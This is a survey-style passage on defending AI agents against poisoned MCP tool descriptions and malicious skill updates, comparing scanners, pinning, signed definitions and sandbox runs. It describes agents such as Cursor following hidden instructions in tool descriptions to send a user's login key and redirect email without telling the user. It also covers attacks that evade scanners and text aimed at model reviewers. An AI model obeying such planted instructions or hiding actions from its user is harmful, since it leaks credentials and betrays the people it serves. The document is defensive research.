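The term "tool poisoning" comes from the security company Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025). The company's researchers connected the coding agent Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description told the model to read the user's login key and a settings file that can hold credentials for other servers, pass both to the tool as an extra input, and not mention it. Cursor followed these instructions when the user asked for a sum.

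A second experiment connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The malicious server's description said that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor sent them there using only the trusted server's tool, even when the user had named another recipient. The company calls this shadowing. A review of the email server alone would find nothing wrong, because the attack depends on which other servers the user has installed.

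Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the notification's two authors, argued in *mcp tool poisoning* (2025) that tool descriptions deserve the same scrutiny as untrusted code.

### How often agents obey

MCPTox, released in August 2025, was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. Its 1,348 test cases, written with the help of language models, are based on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case adds a poisoned tool to a server's real ones and gives the agent an ordinary request. The attack counts as successful only if the agent chooses a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action.

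Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with rates from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. When attacks failed, it was mostly because the model ignored the planted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

Turning on reasoning raised the attacks' success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in each of the four sizes of Qwen3. The most effective attacks changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as an email's recipient, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks in which a supposed background tool triggered an unrelated action succeeded 26.7% of the time.

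The models in MCPTox are now old, and so are most of those in a newer test. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2024 and 2025 through 32 sandboxed cases, five times each, and inspected files and logs to check whether the damage had occurred. Average attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Every model also completed more than 91% of the users' own requests on average, so users would rarely have noticed a failure.

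Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed 34.3% of the attacks in MCPTox and 89.3% of those in *When the Manual Lies*. The gap shows how much these rates depend on the attacks each team writes, so neither figure measures the general risk. The rates also depend on the agent that runs the model. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried one poisoned tool 15 times on each of several combinations of agent and model. GPT-4o always obeyed in an agent built with the open-source framework fast-agent and never obeyed in Cursor. When the team gave the fast-agent version Cursor's system prompt, the attack's success rate fell to 6.7%.

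Two studies of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, reached opposite results. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded in every trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports no successful attacks. Newer models may be more resistant, but the two teams also used different attacks.

### What mcp-scan checks

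Ten days after the notification, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for poisoned descriptions. Users run mcp-scan, now called Snyk Agent Scan, on their own machines. It reads the agent's configuration files to find the installed servers, connects to each one and requests its tool list, as the agent would. It then runs some checks locally and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Invariant's models, which look for malicious instructions.

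Mcp-scan also checks for shadowing by searching for descriptions in which one server refers to another server's tools. A hub that reviews servers one at a time can't make this comparison for a particular user. Mcp-scan records a hash of each description to detect later changes.

A scanner has to start a local server to request its tool list. Zhao and colleagues point out that any malicious code in the server's startup routine will run before the scan is complete, so a user may be attacked before seeing the result. Isolating the server during the scan would limit the damage.

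### Tests on malicious servers

Zhao and colleagues built 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran two scanners on them. Mcp-scan flagged four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It missed the other six servers of that kind and every server of the other 11 kinds. Most of those 11 kinds of attack lie outside the text it examines.

AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's agent-based scanner, read the source code and configuration as well, using GPT-4o. Besides tools, the test servers could offer resources, which are data such as files, and prompts, which are ready-made requests that a user can select. The table shows how many servers of each kind AI-Infra-Guard caught:

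| Malicious part of the server | Caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Startup code | 10 |
| Code behind a resource | 10 |
| Code behind a prompt | 10 |
| Launch settings | 8 |
| Code behind a tool | 7 |
| Content of a resource | 7 |
| Description of a prompt | 5 |
| Tool description | 4 |
| Output of a tool | 2 |
| Server's name and description | 0 |
| Description of a resource | 0 |

The scanner caught 45 of the 50 servers with malicious code or settings, but only 18 of the 60 with malicious text or data. The team also describes its result on the twelfth kind, altered prompt text, as weak. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. The team found the results unstable.

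This is a small test of 2025 scanners with a model that is now old. The team built the servers from a limited set of parts, so servers of the same kind may resemble each other. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't measure the false-positive rate.

### Detectors that read only descriptions

A tool description should be easier to judge than a server's code. It is usually short, and in a poisoning attack the harmful instruction has to be in the text for the model to follow it. The description of a legitimate addition tool doesn't need to mention a login key or give orders about email. Judging code, by contrast, can require following data through many files and knowing where it should go.

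The best detection results come from a test of this simpler task. Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026, *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*) trained three classifiers on tool descriptions, including one based on Google's small language model BERT. None of the three made an error on the 142 descriptions set aside for testing, of which 48 were poisoned and 94 were harmless. The fixed rules in Cisco's MCP Scanner caught 10 of the poisoned descriptions and wrongly flagged 6 of the harmless ones.

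But all the poisoned descriptions came from MCPTox, while the harmless ones came from real servers, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize MCPTox's style. Words that pushed the BERT model toward a malicious verdict included "must," "should" and "will," which also occur in harmless instructions. The team acknowledges that the classifiers would struggle with attacks that differ substantially from the training data. Similar classifiers for skills were much less accurate on skills from unfamiliar sources.

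A detector that treats any instruction as suspicious can raise many false alarms. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) reports that one detector flagged every harmless description in its test, because tool descriptions naturally read like instructions.

Filters that look for openly malicious requests can instead let poisoned descriptions through. *When the Manual Lies* tested a filter based on Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The filter lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 84.4% with GPT-4o, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate rose slightly, from 98.0% to 99.8%. The team attributes this to the attacks presenting the harmful action as a technical requirement of the tool, which makes it look like an ordinary operation.

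Some tool descriptions manipulate the model without giving it harmful instructions. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit poisoning, which contains malicious instructions, from implicit poisoning, which uses exaggerated claims to make the model prefer one tool over its competitors. Its real-world example involves two servers that retrieve programming documentation, Context7 and exa-mcp-server. The exa-mcp-server description praises the server's results and strongly encourages the model to use it for any programming task, so the model may choose it even when the user has asked for Context7.

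A scanner that looks for malicious instructions will pass such a description, and it's debatable whether a hub should block it, since much ordinary advertising makes similar claims. But an attacker can use the same technique to get an agent to send its data to the attacker's tool. Zhao and colleagues describe a related case, a restaurant-booking tool that asks for health information, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions. Its description contains no hidden order, so a reviewer has to judge whether the request fits the tool's purpose, as with skills that send data out.

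### Judging a server's code

Descriptions reveal little about what a server's code does. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) compares scanners on 130 servers with known security holes and 130 without them. Cisco's MCP Scanner, using GPT-5.4 to judge the tools' descriptions and other metadata, missed 95 of the vulnerable servers and flagged 32 of the others. It couldn't detect flaws in how the code handled inputs, and it flagged tools that were legitimately powerful. GPT-5.4 is much newer than the GPT-4o in Zhao and colleagues' test, but a better model can't make up for missing information.

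The same test included MCPSafetyScanner, which sends requests to a running server. It missed 83 vulnerable servers and flagged 56 of the others, partly because it often treated ordinary file access as evidence of an attack. VIPER-MCP itself, which analyzes the code and then tests suspected flaws on the running server, missed 10 vulnerable servers and flagged none of the others. But 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP had discovered their flaws, which gives it an advantage.

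Reading code can also produce many false alarms. *MalTool* (2026) found that AI-Infra-Guard and MCPScan, a scanner from the Chinese company Ant Group, typically flagged between 30% and over 50% of harmless real-world tools. Two researchers inspected 200 tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behavior. VirusTotal flagged none of the harmless tools.

The table brings together the false alarms and misses in these tests:

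| Study | Scanner | What it examined | Harmless items flagged | Dangerous items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattsson and colleagues | Cisco's fixed rules | Descriptions | 6 of 94 | 38 of 48 poisoned |
| Mattsson and colleagues | Trained classifiers | Descriptions | 0 of 94 | 0 of 48 poisoned |
| *VIPER-MCP* | Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 | Descriptions and metadata | 32 of 130 | 95 of 130 vulnerable |
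| *VIPER-MCP* | MCPSafetyScanner with GPT-5.4 | Running server | 56 of 130 | 83 of 130 vulnerable |
| *MalTool* | AI-Infra-Guard, MCPScan | Tools | typically 30% to over 50% | – |

At its 24.6% false-positive rate, Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 would wrongly flag about 2,500 servers in a hub of 10,000 harmless ones, which is too many for automatic blocking.

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved better precision by giving a language model a narrower task. Their system, SCAN-MCP, extracts the code behind each tool and the functions that code calls. A model then proposes paths by which untrusted input could reach a dangerous operation, and fixed checks discard proposals that lack the required evidence or structure. The system also considers combinations of tools. For example, a tool that writes files and one that runs only permitted commands may each seem safe, but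 together they can let someone run a forbidden command from a file.

The team ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers and got 27,123 reports. It then took a sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce every reported problem in a sandbox, doing the same for the reports of four other methods:

| Method | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
| Language model given the whole code | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
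| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Semgrep, a rule-based tool | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| Cisco's scanner, reading code | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The most informative comparison is between SCAN-MCP and the bare model, because both used the same model to look for flaws. Extracting the relevant code and filtering the proposed flaws raised precision by 32 percentage points. But the filters also removed real flaws. Without them, SCAN-MCP found 168 confirmed flaws among 519 reports, instead of 124. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP hadn't reported, so high precision doesn't mean that SCAN-MCP finds most flaws. The true number of flaws in the sample is unknown.

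SCAN-MCP also assumes that the server's author is honest. It looks for mistakes that an outsider could exploit, so its results show how well a model can find servers that Yang and colleagues would call risky rather than malicious. An attacker who writes the code can arrange and disguise it to mislead a reviewer, and the 82.7% doesn't measure how SCAN-MCP would perform against such code. Zha and colleagues left Snyk Agent Scan out of the comparison because it examines installed configurations rather than source code.

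Descriptions may not be easier to judge than code. In Zhao and colleagues' test, AI-Infra-Guard did much better on malicious code than on malicious text, probably because code that steals a file has to open it and send it somewhere, while a sentence can make the same theft sound like routine maintenance. But the result may not hold for code written to hide its purpose. Descriptions are shorter and allow a smaller range of attacks, but a reviewer still has to tell honest rules from dishonest ones.

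### Descriptions written from the code

Ye and colleagues propose replacing the tool author's description with one that a language model writes from the tool's code. Their system, TRUSTDESC, first extracts the relevant code and removes comments, which could contain instructions to the model. After drafting the description, it runs the tool on test tasks and deletes any claims that the results don't support.

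The team tested the system on 52 tools from 12 servers. Agents using the new descriptions completed 4.3% more tasks on average than those using the originals. Writing each description with Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.013 and took 25.7 seconds. The method removes explicit and implicit poisoning from the text the agent reads, without anyone having to decide whether the original was malicious.

However, the attacker may also have written the code. When Ye and colleagues simulated an attacker who repeatedly adapted the code to bias the new description, the success rate stayed between 44.7% and 67.4% over 15 rounds. They consider the system resilient because the rate didn't rise steadily, but the attacker still succeeded about half the time. The approach also requires the source code, so it can't help with a remote server whose operator keeps the code private.

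### Remote servers

Even if the operator of a remote server publishes its source code, a reviewer can't tell from the server's responses alone whether it is running that code. A review can cover the descriptions and outputs the server returns to the reviewer, but not what the server does with the data it receives.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of over 21,000 MCP servers on the public internet in May 2026. The researchers confirmed 640 servers themselves and ran their full set of outside tests on 414. The other 226 had rejected the requests, returned responses in the wrong format or gone offline. The study doesn't report how accurately its tests identify problems.

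Researchers have also tried to infer risks from descriptions alone. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) presents a system that uses a language model to estimate what each tool does and how data could flow between tools. The team evaluated it on 20 open-source servers with 177 sampled tools, withholding the code from the system so that they could check its predictions against the code afterward. The method looks for servers that could pass on malicious text from outside sources. It depends on accurate descriptions, which a malicious operator has no reason to provide.

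### What the user approves

People may read one text about a tool while the model receives another. A server's page on a hub is written for people and is not guaranteed to match the descriptions the server sends to the agent. Agents may also simplify those descriptions for display. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, Cursor asked the user to confirm the use of the adding tool, but the dialog showed a short summary and hid the full input. The user approved the call without being able to see that it would send the login key.

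Other MCP clients had the same problem as Cursor. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested several of them by registering tools with obvious attacks in their descriptions and watching for warnings. It also checked whether approval dialogs showed every input in full without scrolling. It found recurring weaknesses across the clients. The threat-modeling study mentioned earlier lists clients that accepted descriptions without scanning them and didn't let users see all of a tool's inputs before it ran.

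Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full descriptions and marking which text the model receives. That would expose the poisoned adding tool to anyone who read its description. But many users wouldn't read dozens of descriptions closely, and servers can change the text after users approve it. Automatic checks inside the client are more practical because the client has the exact text it will give the model, whereas an outside scanner fetches its own copy.

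The timing of such a check also matters. Mattsson and colleagues built one that runs just before each tool call and classifies the selected tool's description. In MCPTox's attacks, however, the model selects a legitimate tool, and the poisoned one never runs. Even a perfect classifier would examine the legitimate tool's description and let the call through. To stop these attacks, the client has to check every description before adding any of them to the model's context.

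## What happens when an extension changes after review?

A model reviewer reads one set of files, or one list of tool descriptions, at one moment, and its verdict covers only what it read. The author can change the extension the next day. A change can enter in four ways, which differ in who is able to see it:

| What changes | How | Where the change is visible |
|---|---|---|
| The package | The author publishes a new version | In the new files, before anyone installs them |
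| The tool descriptions | An MCP server returns different text, sometimes in the middle of a session | In the server's response to the agent |
| A web page that the extension tells the agent to read | The page's owner rewrites it | On the page, when the agent reads it |
| The code on a remote server | The operator changes what the server does with data | On the operator's machine |

### Three extensions that turned

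In September 2025, an MCP server named postmark-mcp appeared on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked as advertised. According to Koi Security, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark had nothing to do with the package, which impersonated its official server.

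The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17. That left little time for developers to come to rely on the tool, as Koi says they had. The fifteen clean versions covered only two days, so a high version number is poor evidence of a long record. Koi's guess that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked every day depends on assumptions about how many of the package's 1,643 total downloads were in active use.

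Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who also began with harmless copies. In July 2026, the attacker cloned the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name, and the clone's skills appeared on skills.sh on July 5. On July 11, the attacker added a setup document that told agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The skills' main files still described legitimate tasks, and agents opened the setup document only when they needed to install Paperclip.

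By August 2, the install counters for these skills added up to more than 1.7 million. The counters include repeat installs, and many of the skills refer to one another, so the total isn't a count of victims. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack reached. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar notes that users still had to delete installed copies themselves.

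In the third case, the package never changed. The security firm AIR built a skill that supposedly designed web pages with Google's tool Stitch. The skill sent agents to an outside address that AIR controlled for installation instructions. At first, the address led to the genuine documentation. The Hacker News (2026) reported that every scanner AIR tried passed the skill, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those on skills.sh. Once people had installed the skill, AIR rewrote the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

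AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody else has confirmed the number. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes it to AIR. AIR was launching its own skill marketplace, so it had a commercial reason to make the problem look large. The weakness exists regardless of how many agents the skill reached.

AIR's skill was still available in September, when Hoppe (2026) examined it in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. He found that its instructions would have been good advice for any new software library, and that only the address was wrong. A reviewer could have caught the skill by checking whether the address belonged to Google, but would have found nothing wrong on the page by following the link. Blocking every skill that sends agents to outside documentation would also have stopped it, but would have blocked many legitimate skills.

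### Old permissions, new code

Updates would be less dangerous if agents treated them as new extensions. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent products, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. In all seven, a tool kept the permissions a user had granted it after its code changed.

The team's updated tools did their advertised job but also did something the user hadn't asked for, such as sending a credential to an outside address or placing an order. In the main experiment, with GLM-5.3-Flash, the hidden action succeeded every time. When the update instead put new instructions in the tool's description, the attack depended on the model following them and succeeded 20.2% of the time. Some agents ask the user to confirm each use of a tool, but they don't tell the user that the code has changed.

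### What pinning stops

Pinning means recording an extension's exact version or hash when it is approved. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. An agent that pins extensions can refuse one that has changed until someone approves it again.

Pinning protects people who installed a clean version. It would have kept early users of postmark-mcp on version 1.0.15, but it doesn't help anyone whose first install is malicious. That probably includes many of the people affected, since postmark-mcp was clean for only two days and the Paperclip skills for six.

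A pin also has to cover every part of an extension where a change could be harmful. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan hashed only tool descriptions, and Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) found in *SchemaCaps* that it gave no warning when a tool's inputs changed but its description stayed the same. The scanner dropped pinning in version 0.4.6. For extensions that run locally, Kan and colleagues recommend hashing the code together with the other packages it loads, since an attacker could put the harmful change in one of those packages.

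Pinning the files of AIR's skill would have been useless, because the files did not change. A user would have had to pin a copy of the web page. With a remote server, the agent can pin the descriptions it receives, but the operator can change the code behind them while leaving the descriptions the same.

Strict pinning also holds back legitimate updates. Kan and colleagues tested a compromise that accepts a new version if its file closely resembles the old one. They tried it on 40 legitimate updates and three malicious ones. A threshold strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 legitimate ones, and a threshold loose enough to accept every legitimate update let two malicious ones through. File similarity didn't separate the two groups because an attack can be one line long, while a useful new feature can change half the file.

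### How often a user would have to approve

Ameur and colleagues measured how much work pinning would create. They installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each server's tool definitions (each tool's name, description and input specification, or schema) from one release to the next.

A change to the inputs an extension accepts can give an agent new powers. One release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, accepted a command and a time limit. The next release also let the agent choose the shell, which is the program that interprets the command. Old requests still worked, but a user who had allowed only certain commands, with one shell in mind, could no longer be sure what those commands would do.

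The team's own rule, SchemaCaps, asks for approval again if the new schema allows any input that the old one didn't, or if its check can't tell. It accepts changes that only narrow what a tool can do. The table compares it with simpler rules:

| Rule | Asks again when | Re-approvals | Accepts silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | Changes in code alone |
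| Pin the input schema | The inputs change | 1,197 | The above, and new descriptions |
| Compatibility | Old requests might stop working | 617 | The above, and 412 changes that allow new inputs |
| SchemaCaps | New inputs become possible | 645 | Changes in code alone, new descriptions, and narrower inputs |

Every rule also flags the 907 tools that were new in a release. Checking compatibility takes almost as much work as SchemaCaps but mostly tests for the wrong thing, since an update may break old requests harmlessly or add a destination for data without breaking anything.

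The burden falls mostly on users of third-party servers. In the 228 comparisons between releases of these servers, pinning the whole definition would have required 1,895 re-approvals, or about eight per update, compared with fewer than three with SchemaCaps. A user who gets eight questions at a time is likely to approve them without reading them. Ameur and colleagues warn that users may approve automatically even with 645 questions, but they haven't tested how users respond.

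SchemaCaps requires fewer re-approvals partly because it ignores descriptions, which is where tool-description poisoning happens. Of the 2,004 re-approvals under full pinning, 807 concerned only a changed description or title. A client that used SchemaCaps would need another check for these changes. A model, rather than the user, could compare the old and new wording, but the study didn't try this.

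The team also checked what existing software does when an approved tool starts accepting new inputs:

| Software | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python toolkits for building clients | They accept the new definition silently | Test and source code |
| Vercel AI SDK, a toolkit for AI applications | It accepts silently, unless the developer turns on a check that reports any change | Test and source code |
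| VS Code | The old approval still applies, because it is tied to the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code | It loads the new definition, and permission rules go by the tool's name | Documentation |
| mcp-scan, up to version 0.4.5 | It gives no warning unless the description changes too | Test and source code |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Unknown | Documentation doesn't cover it |

None of the products whose behavior the team could determine asks the user for approval again by default when an extension changes. Browsers treat a comparable change more strictly, disabling an extension when an update adds a permission.

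### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes building re-approval into the protocol. Under this scheme, a tool's provider writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Clients use the matching public key to confirm who signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since.

When a client receives a tool definition, it first checks the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. It then looks for an earlier approval. If the version number is new, the client asks the user to approve the tool again. If the number is the same but the hash of the contents differs, the client treats the change as tampering and also asks for approval again. If the number is lower than before, the client logs a warning and continues only if its policy allows it. The client stores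 the hash of whatever the user approved.

Signatures would help against impersonators, because a client that had Postmark's public key could tell that someone else had signed postmark-mcp. They would be less useful against a dishonest provider, because a signature identifies the author but doesn't reveal the author's intentions. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 with his own key, and users would have seen a request to approve a new version of a tool whose visible definition looked unchanged.

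Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that changes the user's desktop picture. Weeks after the user approves it, the operator changes the server's code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads it. The version number stays the same. To catch such changes, ETDI allows a definition to include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests the server accepts and the responses it gives.

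But the contract doesn't describe everything the code does. If the new code copies data it already receives, the contract and its hash can stay the same. A dishonest operator could also leave the old contract in place. ETDI therefore shows only the changes an operator declares.

The proposal also has practical drawbacks. Providers have to keep their keys safe, users get a request for every new version, and the scheme protects few people until many clients and servers adopt it. Bhatt and colleagues offer example code and a security argument, but they do not measure how well users would judge the requests.

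### Reviewing the update itself

A pin can show that something changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is safe. A model could do this by reviewing the whole new version as a new submission, or by reading only the changes.

Kan and colleagues tested the first method by having Cisco's MCP Scanner, with GLM-5.3-Flash, compare each updated tool's code with its description before the agent could use the tool. The scanner rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates and passed the harmless code in all 100 checks. However, the malicious updates had only three goals, each plainly unrelated to the tool's job of cleaning up text. When the team disguised the code, the scanner rejected only 6.7% of malicious updates.

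Reading only what changed between versions should make a small attack easier to see. A reviewer comparing postmark-mcp 1.0.16 with the previous version would have seen one new line, which sent every email to a fixed outside address. Koi says its automated risk engine flagged the package because the package's behavior changed in that version.

The closest test on skills is in *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026). The team took 100 real skills from SkillsMP and made two updates to each, a harmless rewrite by a language model and a malicious version. The malicious versions were split into five groups of 20, which asked for more permissions, added malicious instructions, swapped in more powerful tools, added untrusted packages or came from a false publisher.

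Their checker, EvolutionGuard, uses fixed rules and a small model instead of having a language model read the changes. The rules compare the publisher, version number, permissions, tools and packages of the two versions, and they caught all 80 malicious updates in the four groups that changed such fields. For the other 20, the small model turns each version's instructions into a list of numbers representing their meaning. The checker scores how similar the two lists are, with 1 meaning the same direction, and flags the update if the score falls below a threshold.

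| Similarity threshold | Malicious updates caught | Harmless updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 2% |

The perfect detection rate reflects the attacks more than the method. None of the 20 malicious rewrites scored above 0.46, so they must have changed the instructions a great deal. An attacker who added one sentence to a long skill would barely move the score. If the CSV skill described earlier had gained its upload step in a later version, most of its text would have stayed the same. The attackers in the test also didn't adapt to the checker, and the team measured its thresholds on the same 200 updates.

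Harmless updates change instructions too. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the revisions of 3,159 skills in 856 repositories and found that most revisions change a rule or procedure, so a changed instruction is weak evidence of an attack. If 1 in 300 updates were malicious, and a detector caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of harmless updates, only about 6% of the flagged updates would be attacks. Badhe and colleagues recommend sending flagged updates to a person or a second model instead of blocking them automatically.

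Direct evidence on how well models review changes between versions comes from ordinary software. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and Krishnamurthy (2025) planted three kinds of malware in six open-source programs and had a model summarize the changes between compiled versions. The system's malware alerts were right 98% of the time, but it found only 64% of the malware. Compiled code is much harder to read than the text of a skill, and the models are from 2025 or earlier, so a current model reading skill updates might do better. An attacker could still spread a change over several updates, each harmless by itself, so a reviewer would need to see the complete new version as well as the differences.

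### Scan again or wait

Scanning every update is quick and cheap, since Kan and colleagues' review took 18 seconds and cost about half a cent per tool. But each scan is another chance for a false alarm. In the main comparison, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 blocked 6.3% of harmless skills. At that rate, an honest author would have about a 50% chance of being blocked at least once in ten updates, if the scanner's mistakes on successive versions were independent. They probably aren't, because most of the text carries over, so the real figure should be lower.

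*How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that most changes to skills on GitHub occur in a small subset, so a hub could review those skills more closely.

A hub or user can instead wait before accepting an update, so that other people have time to find a problem. Package registries have more experience with waiting periods. How long a wait would need to be depends on how closely anyone is watching:

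| Extension or package | Turned malicious or appeared | Exposed or removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp on npm | September 17, 2025 | September 25, 2025 | 8 days |
| Paperclip skills on skills.sh | July 11, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | 22 days |
| First package by the Paperclip attacker on PyPI | July 13, 2026 | July 13, 2026 | under 2 hours |
| Second package by the same attacker on PyPI | July 20, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | under 1 hour |

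The date for postmark-mcp is the date of Koi's report, as given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A wait of one day would have been enough for the packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and ten days for postmark-mcp. Even three weeks would have been too short for the Paperclip skills, although the same person was behind them and the PyPI packages. The malicious instructions were in the skills' repository as readable text the whole time, so a new scan on July 11 could at least have examined them.

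Waiting also delays security fixes. That may matter less for skills, because *How Agent Skills Evolve* found that changes meant to improve security rarely reduced observable risk. But MCP servers are ordinary programs, and a delayed fix can leave open a vulnerability that attackers already know about. Scanning each update immediately and again after a short wait would combine the two methods, and urgent fixes could take a faster route.

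Reviewers can scan a change and hold it back only when it arrives as a new version of a package. Tool descriptions can change between connections, and the client has to check them itself. A web page or the code on a remote server has no version to scan or hold back, so a reviewer can only judge whether the extension should depend on something that a stranger can rewrite.

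## What does a passing verdict prove, and does running the extension add to it?

A passing verdict means a scanner found nothing in an extension serious enough to block. Suppose 1 in 300 skills on a hub is malicious, and the hub uses skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which caught 93% of malicious skills in the main comparison. A skill that passes then has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being malicious. But if attackers learned to write skills that the scanner caught only 10% of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 310, barely better than the 1 in 300 for an unscanned skill.

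Researchers seldom go back and read the skills that pass. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub and labeled 5,971 of them benign. Reviewers then read a random sample of 140 of the skills labeled benign in full and found no missed attack. With 95% confidence, at most about 2.1% of the skills that passed are attacks. This is weaker evidence for the scan than it looks, because attacks are rare. If 1 in 300 skills is malicious, a random sample of 140 unscanned skills would contain no attack 63% of the time.

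A pass also doesn't indicate how much damage a skill could do. Pandey and colleagues gave each skill an exposure score based on the reach of its abilities, such as running commands or reading credentials. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, four in five had a benign verdict.

### Attackers can test before they publish

Several scanners, including skill-scanner and SkillSpector, are open source, so an attacker can test a skill against them as often as necessary and publish only a version that passes. Most benchmarks are easier for scanners because their attacks weren't tuned to the scanners under review. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test skills designed to evade their own system.

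*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) reported that over 90% of the malicious skills they had disguised got past each of eight scanners. Five of the eight don't use a language model, so this is weaker evidence about language-model reviewers.

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers including skill-vetter, the most accurate in the main comparison, on two ordinary benchmarks and four sets of skills that researchers had altered to evade scanners while keeping them harmful. Skill-vetter caught 97% to 99% of the malicious skills in the ordinary benchmarks, but only 0% to 22% in the altered sets. Cisco's skill-scanner, used with a model, caught 28% to 98%, depending on the set.

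### The reviewer reads what the attacker wrote

A language model receives both its own instructions and the material it is judging as text, so a model reviewer has to read a skill's instructions without following them. An attacker can add text aimed at the reviewer to try to change its verdict. Ji and colleagues cite research showing that injected text can deceive safety checks built on language models.

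*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures how much attackers gain by adapting, though it covers defenses for working agents, not skill reviewers. The best defenses stopped most attacks from a fixed list, but up to 50% of attacks succeeded when attackers could see the outcome and revise their text. A hub that shows publishers its scan results gives attackers similar feedback.

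An attacker may not need to address the reviewer if the reviewer believes the skill's documentation. One skill in Li and colleagues' test, oura-briefing, claims that its cleanup script deletes temporary files only after the user confirms. Skill-vetter accepted the claim and passed the skill with 95% confidence. The script contains no such check, and it deleted decoy files when the team ran it without confirming anything. A more careful reader could have found this in the script, but running the skill showed it without relying on the author's claims.

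### What happens in a sandbox run

In a sandbox run, testers install the extension on an isolated machine, have an agent use it, and record the agent's tool calls, the programs started, the files changed and the network connections made. The most reliable records come from the operating system, because every program must go through it to open a file or a connection. An agent's own account can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested a skill called browser-use on a machine that lacked the program it needed, and all ten tasks were still reported as successful.

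The run reveals only what the task sets off, so much depends on how testers choose tasks. Five teams did this differently:

| Team | What the agent was given to do | Who or what judged the record |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Documented commands, and requests that GPT-5.2 wrote from the skill's description, with three to five runs per skill | Two researchers |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | The safe parts of the skill, with a note of every step the agent refused and why | Fixed scoring, then a language model |
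| Pandey and colleagues | One session with the skill | Usually a language model from another company |
| Li and colleagues | Tests aimed at suspicious passages in the skill's files | A language model |
| Ji and colleagues | One session with the skill | Fixed rules about where data may go |

Li and colleagues' system, SkillSentry, uses a model to work out which files, operations and destinations the advertised task requires. The model then searches the skill's files for behavior that might go beyond those requirements and writes a test for each case, specifying what should trigger the behavior and what would prove it happened. Another model pass discards tests that the files don't support.

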